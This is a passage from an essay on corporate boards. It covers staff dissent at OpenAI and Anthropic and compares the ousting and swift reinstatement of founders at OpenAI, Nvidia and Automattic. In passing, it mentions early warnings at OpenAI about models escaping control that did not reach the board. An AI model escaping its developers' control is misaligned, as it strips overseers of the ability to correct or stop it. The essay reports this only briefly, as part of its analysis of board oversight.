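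OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company dismissed the worry as groundless, which is unusual when companies respond to anonymous criticism.

"Many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and a director can't call unnamed employees. The report is still more useful to a board than the petition was, because it concerns particular models and a decision that the companies haven't yet made. At OpenAI, that decision could also affect the board's own power, because the company would need the SSC's approval less often if it kept its strongest models internal. The SSC's members should want to know about the debate for that reason alone, and it would be a bad sign if they learned of it from Axios.

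### Informing the board or steering the company

Some people in Washington think researchers already have too much influence. One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and policymakers complained that AI companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. According to Curi, any agreement the companies make with the government or each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists.

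A serious objection to such petitions is that the researchers who sign them, unlike directors, are not legally answerable for the result. Nobody elected these researchers, and the most influential are those whom rivals would pay the most to hire, which is a poor way to choose who decides public policy. They may also be wrong about the risks or the remedy.

The cases suggest that staff influence is fairly narrow. Staff got some or all of what they wanted on a private donation and on the company's position on a few bills. Executives also had other reasons to give way on regulation, since political hostility to AI was growing and some rules seemed inevitable. Staff had less success when they wanted something that would make the company lose its lead. Four months after a thousand people asked for a slower pace, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models much more capable than any they had released.

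The worry about secrets is more justified. Someone gave reporters OpenAI's Slack messages, and someone told The Information about the technique behind Astra. The Slack messages came out more than three months after Brockman had dropped the donation, so the leak revealed the staff's success but did not cause it. The Astra story may have done damage. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who shared the concern it described, say it hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. An employee who takes a secret to a director avoids exposing the company to such harm, so a board that wants fewer leaks has a reason to make itself easier to reach.

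It is harder to judge whether public dissent informs boards, because a director can read a petition and act on it without telling anyone. The most plausible visible example is the OpenAI Foundation's appointment of Paul Christiano in September, two months after the petition. The restructuring terms already required the Foundation to appoint someone, but not someone as worried about losing control of AI as Christiano. The staff's concerns may have influenced that choice, though Christiano's expertise would also explain it.

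Public dissent is in any case a poor substitute for a working channel, since it usually comes late and leaves out the confidential details that a director most needs. Its value to a board depends on people being willing to speak at all, which is why the dispute over a chilling effect matters. As an invented example, suppose that everyone who notices a problem has a 30% chance of reporting it, and that a few abrupt dismissals cut this to 5%. If ten people have noticed, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks falls from 97% to 40%. If only three have noticed, it falls from

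1 − 0.7³ = 66% to 1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

Fear therefore does the most harm where few people know about a problem, as with the odd messages that one OpenAI team saw in May. Directors would have trouble detecting that fear, because they would receive fewer reports, which would also happen if the company had become safer.

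## Other boards that moved against a founder

OpenAI's directors may have failed to keep Sam Altman out in 2023 because they ran a nonprofit, with no owners to back them and no shares to offer the staff, or because almost any board would lose to a founder whom investors and employees consider indispensable. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia and Automattic, two for-profit companies with no nonprofit parent, each parted with a founder and had him back within days. Their experience helps to separate the two explanations.

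### Jensen Huang's eleven days away

Huang co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years when news organisations reported in early November that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. On 8 November Nvidia announced an investigation under its independent directors. The board said that it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that company secrets had leaked. The same day, in an email to staff titled *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. According to press reports, US intelligence suspected one woman of being a Chinese asset. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

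Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm. On 12 November Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director. In its announcement, Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the directors had demanded his resignation. They had declared their confidence in him only four days earlier. But on 17 November Harvey Jones, whom they had just made the board's first chair, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The directors seem to have wanted him gone at least by then. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive and kept her old job.

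The campaign for Huang's return came largely from outside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports that Elon Musk and many founders of technology companies lobbied for it. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, "Except the board. But they are not in tech." He was wrong about at least Jones, who used to run Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. The campaigners also had interests of their own, as some investors feared that without Huang, Nvidia would invest less in other AI companies.

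On Sunday 22 November, President Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The next day, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said that after several meetings the directors were satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead", and that input from senior levels of the US government had made them confident his return posed no national security risk. According to Trump, the attorney general said the government knew of nothing illegal that Huang had done.

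Trump said he had "convinced" the board. Neither he nor the directors have published what he told them, and politicians often claim credit for decisions others had already made. But Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump let the news slip to a PBS reporter just before the company announced it, so someone had probably told the White House how the vote would go. The directors are unlikely to have treated his post as just another opinion, because Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China and several government investigations of the company were under way.

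Nvidia's share price gives a rough idea of how much investors valued Huang, though the figures are hard to reconcile. On the day he resigned, the shares fell by 12% or 14% at the opening, depending on the news report, but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They rose roughly 34% on the day he returned. If investors thought only that Huang was a far better manager than anyone else, most of the fall should have come on 12 November. The shares fell sharply in the week Jones ruled out his return, so perhaps investors had expected him back until then. They may also have valued the goodwill he seemed to have in Washington. In that case, the founder's political connections put as much pressure on the board as his talent did.

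### What Nvidia's directors had not heard

Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had not disclosed to the board his affair with the woman at the centre of the reports, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Nvidia says the directors opened their investigation "following media reports". So they learned of their chief executive's possible conflict of interest from journalists, although company policies required him to report it.

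That account comes from Nvidia's *Notification of Late Filing* (2026), which the company sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 4 December because its quarterly report was not ready. The investigation, which was still going on, first examined whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, broke US law or company policy. It now includes what Nvidia calls violations of its policies by Huang, concerning relationships with employees, and by Ajay Puri, its former head of worldwide field operations, concerning a relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The investigators are also looking for breaches of export controls. Nvidia has not announced a finding that anyone broke the law.

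Nvidia also admitted to material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error in a company's published accounts. In Nvidia's words, senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as its policies required. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, writes that the auditor's earlier approval of the controls no longer holds. But Nvidia had found no resulting errors in the statements it had already published, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). The company expected to file the quarterly report by 9 December, within the five extra days that the rules allow.

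Nvidia's most relevant admission for boards concerns reports from inside the company. *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the company's notice as saying that the outcomes of earlier reports about a "former executive officer" had not gone to "the appropriate personnel". Nvidia's policy did not specify when staff had to escalate such matters, even those involving executive officers. The word "former" suggests that these reports were not about Huang, who was back in office. Even so, somebody at Nvidia had used the proper channel to complain about one of its most senior people, and the complaint was not passed all the way up. The same apparently happened to early warnings at OpenAI about its escaping models.

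Nvidia has since built more direct reporting lines to its board than any frontier AI company has announced. On 17 November, with Huang out of office, it created a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to this committee, and also to the chief executive on day-to-day operations. This double reporting line fits the prediction, based on Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, that such lines grow stronger after a failure. The committee must meet at least quarterly, partly without management. Nvidia did not say whether the committee must approve the dismissal of either team's head. Huang has been chief executive since 23 November, so both teams now also report to him.

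Kress, the finance chief, is in a similar position. She ran the company for 11 days, went back to working for Huang, and then signed the notice about the tone set by senior management. On 1 December she had told a conference that she still expected the quarterly report to be on time. She and Huang will both have to certify it, so she has an especially strong reason to talk to the audit committee alone.

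Nvidia's directors said they had "every confidence" in Huang before their investigation of him was finished, so a damaging result would now reflect badly on their judgement as well as his. OpenAI's new directors faced much the same problem when they oversaw the WilmerHale review. Nvidia's investigation had at least begun, and its lawyers had been chosen, before Huang came back.

### Automattic's 33 hours

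Automattic owns WordPress.com and Tumblr. On 9 September 2026, its six-member board voted to put its founder and chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on paid leave. Roytburg (2026), in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*, reports that Mullenweg told the staff himself on Slack. He wrote that he had voted against the leave and that the finance chief, Mark Davies, had "conspired" with three directors, Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker, "behind my back". Thirty-three hours later, Mullenweg was running the company again and the three directors had gone, along with Davies and the chief legal officer.

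If Mullenweg's account is right, this is the clearest recent case of an executive joining directors against a chief executive, but it is poorly documented. Mullenweg has not said why the board acted, the directors have not explained themselves in public, and neither he nor the board answered Fortune's questions. Davies may have brought the directors a problem that they then acted on, or the directors may have decided to act on their own and asked Davies to help. The legal chief's departure on the same day suggests involvement but does not establish it.

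One plausible subject was Automattic's long fight with WP Engine, which hosts WordPress sites. In October 2024 WP Engine sued Automattic and its founder, Matt Mullenweg, alleging that they tried to extort money from it. It has since added antitrust claims, which could triple any damages it wins. It has also accused Mullenweg of bad faith over lost devices that held messages it wanted as evidence. Mullenweg disputes the case, and in October the judge said he was leaning against punishing Automattic over the devices. A finance chief and a legal chief would both have good reason to take such a lawsuit to the board, but nobody involved has confirmed that they did.

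Mullenweg named three directors who voted for his leave. If all six had voted and the other two had sided with him, the motion would have failed in a tie, so presumably at least one director abstained or was absent. It is also hard to see how he got the decision reversed. With two allies he could have tied a vote of the full board, but he could not have won one unless a director from the other side relented or left.

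Shareholders could have reversed the board's decision faster, because Delaware law normally lets the holders of a majority of votes replace directors by signing a document, without calling a meeting. A founder who controlled that majority could do this in an afternoon, which would explain how quickly the decision was reversed and why directors left. Fortune's account does not establish how many votes Mullenweg controlled. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg that they had learned of the board's move from the news and could not understand how Mullenweg had undone it. If outside investors were not asked, he probably either had the votes already or persuaded the directors to leave without a contest.

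The staff do not appear to have played the same role as OpenAI's. The WP Engine dispute had already led 159 employees to leave, including many of those who disagreed with Mullenweg. Hirschman's argument about exit applies here, because many of the people who might have supported the directors had left before the board acted.

### The three boards compared

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 | Automattic, 2026 |
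|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to remove | A nonprofit board that chose its own members | A board elected by shareholders; Huang owns only a few per cent of the shares | The board, but whoever holds most of the votes could replace it; the holder is not publicly established |
| Source of the board's information | Two senior executives and the directors' own experience | Press reports | Unknown; Mullenweg blames the finance chief |
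| Explanation given | Altman was not "consistently candid"; no examples | None for the resignation | None |
| Staff and investors | Nearly all staff threatened to leave; investors pressed for his return | Shares fell; other companies' founders campaigned for him | One large investor heard from the news; no known staff revolt |
| Time to reversal | About 106 hours | 11 days | 33 hours |
| The directors | Three of the four who removed him left | Jones stayed as chair; no departures announced with the reversal | The three he named left |

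Nvidia's case is strong evidence against the idea that the nonprofit structure caused the reversal at OpenAI. Nvidia's directors had a conventional duty to shareholders, an experienced interim chief who did not defect, and a founder without the votes to overrule them, yet they reversed their decision six days after ruling out a reversal. Automattic is weaker evidence because, if Mullenweg controlled the votes, the directors never had a realistic chance and his talent hardly mattered.

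The nonprofit structure probably explains some of what happened at OpenAI. Its directors did not need shareholders' support to act, and Helen Toner could argue that the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission, which no Nvidia director could have done. A charity's board may therefore be more willing to dismiss a founder and slower to give in, but no better at making the dismissal last.

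Explanations seem to have mattered less than the testimony from OpenAI suggests. All three boards gave the public little or no reason for the founder's departure, so comparing them cannot show whether a full explanation would have helped. But everyone at Nvidia knew roughly what the trouble was, because Huang had admitted part of it and newspapers had reported the rest, and many investors still wanted him back.

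### How often boards dismiss founders

These three cases are a bad sample of boardroom disputes. They are here because they made news, which they did largely because the founder came back. When a board spends several weeks reaching agreement with its investors, negotiates a generous exit and gives an uncontroversial reason for the founder's departure, Fortune seldom publishes a long investigation. All three founders returned, so without a comparison with founders who stayed out, the cases also cannot show that being a founder is what brought them back.

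There are plenty of those. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s and reported the results in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). After three years, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter went on to lead their company's stock market listing. About four in five of those who gave up the job did so under pressure. On those proportions, the first three years alone would have produced some

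212 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 85 forced departures.

Most people have heard of none of them.

Large companies dismiss their chief executives much less often. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor put the rate at about 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰). His model matched this rate only if boards acted as though replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that figure to directors' reluctance rather than to a real cost to the company.

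Neither rate fits OpenAI well. Young start-ups usually replace founders when they need more money from their investors, who often sit on the board. A founder who still runs a company worth tens of billions of dollars has already survived that stage, either by being unusually good or by keeping control of the votes. Taylor's figure covers hired managers as well as founders. A board is probably less likely to remove a successful founder than either study suggests, but founders who are removed usually stay out.

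Travis Kalanick co-founded Uber, held shares with extra votes, and was known in 2017 as the person who had made the company what it was. He resigned that June after several of its largest investors demanded it, and he never ran Uber again. The investors had agreed among themselves before they approached him, whereas OpenAI's directors did not warn Microsoft, and Automattic's apparently did not warn BlackRock. Nvidia's directors could not easily consult their public shareholders in private, and the company's president disagreed with them.
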